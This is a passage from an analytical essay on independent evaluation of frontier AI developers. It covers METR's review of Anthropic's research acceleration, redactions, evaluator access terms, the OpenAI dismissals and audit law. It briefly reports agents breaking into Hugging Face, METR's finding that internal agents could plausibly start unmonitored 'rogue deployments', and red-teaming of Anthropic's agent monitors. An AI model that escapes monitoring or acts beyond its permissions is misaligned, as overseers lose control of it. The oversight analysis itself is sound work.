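Most of the case for the finding is not public, however. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores were the part Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Refuting the published argument may therefore not refute the stronger one, which supporters have to take on trust.

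Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers speed up. The second reason has some merit, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR was studying, but it does not help readers judge whether to believe 1.4 or 1.9.

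Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the German version of the report).

### Two filings in nine days

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about their main risks. In a filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its threshold, though it had not found that any current model had crossed it. It also admitted that it had not always recognised past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report.

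METR published its findings three days later. In a filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had now met the threshold. It based this on the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold.

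These statements can all be true, because the November announcement was partly a forecast. But the answer depends heavily on whether the company or the model is being rated. An investor who read the filing would learn that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, while a customer who read the system card would learn that the model had not.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | Faster by less than a factor of 2; threshold not met |
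| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Faster by a factor of at least 1.5 |
| Before 5 November | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Faster by a factor of about 1.7 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, share filing | May soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Faster by a factor of about 1.9; July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic, share filing | Threshold met, based on expected models |

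### Whether METR's work changed the rating

METR's reports may not have prompted the announcement, which came five days later, because Anthropic seems to have been moving in this direction already. Before METR published anything about the acceleration, Anthropic had published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 and warned investors that the threshold was close. According to McCandlish, the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

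However, Anthropic could have learned METR's view before publication. METR's staff had been inside the company since August, and two of Anthropic's leading experts on the question met them frequently. METR finished on 29 October, and Anthropic had to read the full report before redacting it. The people who drafted the 2 November filing may well have known the main result.

Anthropic may also have preferred to disclose the problem before METR did, like the Argentine loan officers who expected a successor. It knew that METR would soon publish, and it would have looked careless or evasive if it had just told investors nothing about the threshold. But US law also gave it a strong reason to be candid, because companies are liable for misleading statements in share filings.

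New evidence could have changed the rating even without a reviewer. Anthropic finished training two more models between August and October, and their scores raised the estimate. The 10 November announcement also depended on the company's expectations for future models, which it could have formed by itself. The forecasts METR saw for a future model came from Anthropic.

Nearly everything else METR used also came from Anthropic. METR calculated the 1.9 figure from Anthropic's index and test scores, with help from Anthropic's staff, so an error in the index would have misled both organisations. METR contributed an independent analysis of the data and reported that the public account in August had understated what Anthropic's private data showed.

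METR's own change of mind also suggests that the data persuaded the reviewer, rather than the reviewer persuading the company. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team had reasoned that progress gets harder over time and depends heavily on computing power, so a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. A reviewer who reports the opposite of what it expected is more believable than one who confirms its own prediction. But METR could hardly have been pressing Anthropic for a higher rating all year if it did not think one was justified until it saw the company's figures.

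Most likely, Anthropic's measurements would have led it to the same announcement eventually, and METR made it do so sooner or more plainly. Dated records of Anthropic's internal estimates from September and October would test this. If the estimates were already at 2 before METR presented its results, the review made little difference to the conclusion. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands in relation to its policy. That analysis would need to include the earlier estimates, as well as the latest figure, to show whether the review made a difference.

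It is also uncertain whether the new position is more accurate than August's. If the true ratio in July was 1.9, "less than a factor of 2" was correct, but Anthropic should have said how close the ratio was to 2. If the right baseline is research without help from AI, the company had probably crossed the threshold by then, which would make its self-rating wrong. The November announcement will be easier to check, because it depends on models that Anthropic will soon be able to test.

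## What reviewers of AI developers may see, publish and refuse

METR could measure Anthropic's research pace only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence to publish. The terms of access limit what kind of review is possible. A reviewer who has only the finished report can challenge its reasoning but needs records and interviews to verify its facts. Other terms determine what readers outside the company learn, including whether they hear about a disagreement.

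METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude in 2023, but later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that the tests were informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model.

### METR's terms from one review to the next

METR has negotiated access separately for each review, and the terms have varied.

| Published in | Subject | What METR could see | What the company kept private | METR's comment on this |
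|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot risk report | Full report, internal documents, interviews with staff | Parts of the report and its answers to METR's checklist | Redactions to the report justified on balance |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | Full report and written answers | Five passages | Publishing them would have helped readers little, though part of one could be public |
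| May 2026 | Anthropic's rating for automated research | The report and some internal evidence | Evidence that the report only summarised | METR did not assess whether it should be public |
| May 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | The best internal models and confidential information | Any confidential facts about itself | METR would mention only redactions it thought highly relevant |
| August 2026 | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | Transcripts, over six days on site | Confidential information | Nothing else important to the conclusions was missing |

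In the first two reviews, Anthropic let METR compare the public report with the full one. METR asked whether the stated reasons for each redaction were true, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's objections. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some details about how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it.

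In March 2026, Anthropic labelled four of its five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. Readers of the public report could not have made this small correction themselves.

This check covers only text that a company has written and then removed. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private correspondence. In the May review of automated research, METR had no specific redactions to comment on (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026), although the argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. A company can therefore withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report.

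METR's access has grown since 2025, but the material it cannot publish has also become more important. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions in March, whereas those in its November report contained most of its best evidence. Deeper access probably makes a reviewer's judgement more accurate, but it also makes that judgement harder for others to check.

### A report on four companies

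METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is its most independent assessment so far. It examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It was a re-rating, unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored the models and how fast they were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

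METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

A company could withdraw silently at any time until it approved the release of its first confidential fact, so it could read METR's private report and then leave. Suppose eight companies joined such an exercise and METR's private reports on three of them were alarming. If those three left, readers would see a report on the other five and no sign that the worst cases were missing. There is no public evidence that any company withdrew from METR's exercise, but the terms would have kept a withdrawal hidden.

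METR also disclosed that it had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It was also reluctant to contest some redactions because it wanted to preserve its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises makes the report more credible. But a report that avoids comparing companies cannot show which of them rates its own risk too low.

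### The promise of employee-level access

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with much the same access as its own staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first one at an AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. This was verification of a control, and a reviewer who only read a risk report would probably not have found the same weaknesses.

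The second was the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR conducted at OpenAI with Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually received. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

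In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord encourages each company to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify what that reviewer may see or publish.

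Reuters reported that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information. One contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

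Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

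These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic can therefore block publication of SecureBio's review, which covers the rating Anthropic had to correct after finding the gap in its weapons filters. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

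Anthropic originally named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. The Gujarat experiment tested a remedy for this kind of conflict, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators.

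### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but it has not published the details.

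Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

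Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In both accounts, contact with outsiders played some part in the firings. They differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason they were fired. The public cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee could have shared more than the rules permitted while helping an investigation that the company had invited.

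The effect on reviews doesn't depend entirely on who is right. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell an evaluator less. A written list of what staff may share with evaluators would reduce that fear and make real leaks easier to identify. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

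### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other evaluators. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

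METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. METR had asked for a broader survey, including incidents inside the company, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have also provisionally agreed on a study of OpenAI's monitoring.

The table compares two of the new arrangements with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

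| | Recommended | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar work | Roughly equal to that of risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Length | Continuous | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | No approval needed | Two reports |
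| Redactions | Only narrowly defined sensitive information | Only narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Evaluator's right to respond | Can say whether a redaction matters | Can dispute a redaction publicly | Can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a false rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

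Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers also see the terms as a retreat from the promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

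### How free METR is to disagree

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges questions METR's independence because of its social ties to Anthropic, its staffing and Anthropic's ability to revoke its access. These concerns would remain even if neither organisation paid the other.

METR's safeguards deal mostly with money. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* (METR, October 2026). It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the developers, which it needs for its tests. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from going easy on a friend or a possible future employer.

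METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a company's goodwill. But it would also lose its access to that company. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists since 2023, 12 were produced in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. METR can test public models from OpenAI or Anthropic without permission, but it needs permission to study their training or internal agents.

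The October statement proposes that developers let METR study incidents inside the company, whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on its access. These terms would make it harder for a company to hide a problem, but one that disliked the results could still decline the next assessment.

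METR's record is the best evidence that it can disagree with developers. It reported that Anthropic's public account understated how much Anthropic's research had accelerated, and it helped reveal the scale of the Hugging Face incident. These reports embarrassed companies whose cooperation METR needed. But METR admitted to some subtler concessions in its four-company report, and it may have made others. Its bargaining position has probably improved since September, because developers that have publicly promised outside review now need credible reviewers.

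Reviewers also have to convince companies that they can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. This protects the company, but fewer colleagues can check the researchers' reasoning.

### Levels of assurance

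Readers need some way to tell a review of a finished document from a six-person team with company laptops. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as a minimum for all frontier AI.
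- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole. The proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Level 3 requires auditors to take still less for granted. The proposal does not consider it feasible yet.
- Level 4, which is also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

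The Hugging Face investigation shows why the highest level is difficult. METR and Redwood noticed that transcripts were missing, but investigators who notice some gaps cannot be sure they have found them all. There is no suggestion that OpenAI withheld the transcripts deliberately.

The proposal also recommends that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop being true, since a model or its safeguards can change within days. It calls for a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and for a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American audit firms. The American body's records helped researchers work out why financial auditors had missed weak controls, so inspection can expose bad reviews even if it does not prevent them.

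Charnock and colleagues also want a senior employee to be responsible for the company's response to a review, and the board to hear about serious unresolved concerns. The company would publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress. These records would make it much easier to tell whether a review had changed a rating.

Many of these proposals come from people who would do the auditing. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include several METR employees, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits. Both papers rely on a few early trials and on comparisons with industries such as banking. The trials are good evidence that outsiders can find broken safeguards, but they do not yet show that outsiders can estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than the developer.

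### What the law requires

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. It allows exceptions, for instance when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The requirement does not give evaluators employee-level access or have them review the company's final risk rating.

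California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes much the same approach.

Illinois goes further. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent audit every year from January 2028 and publish a summary, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework. The developer hires the auditor, as companies do for financial audits and as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

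An Illinois auditor could find that a developer followed its framework perfectly even if the developer's risk rating was far too low. For example, a framework might require three experts to discuss the risk of a biological attack and the chief executive to approve their rating. A compliance audit could confirm that both steps happened without assessing whether "very low" was the right rating.

No federal law requires outside assessment of frontier models. Congress has a proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in the autumn was a variation on it. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's version stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but objects that it would override much of the existing state law. If Congress overrode Illinois's audit requirement before 2028, the requirement would never take effect.
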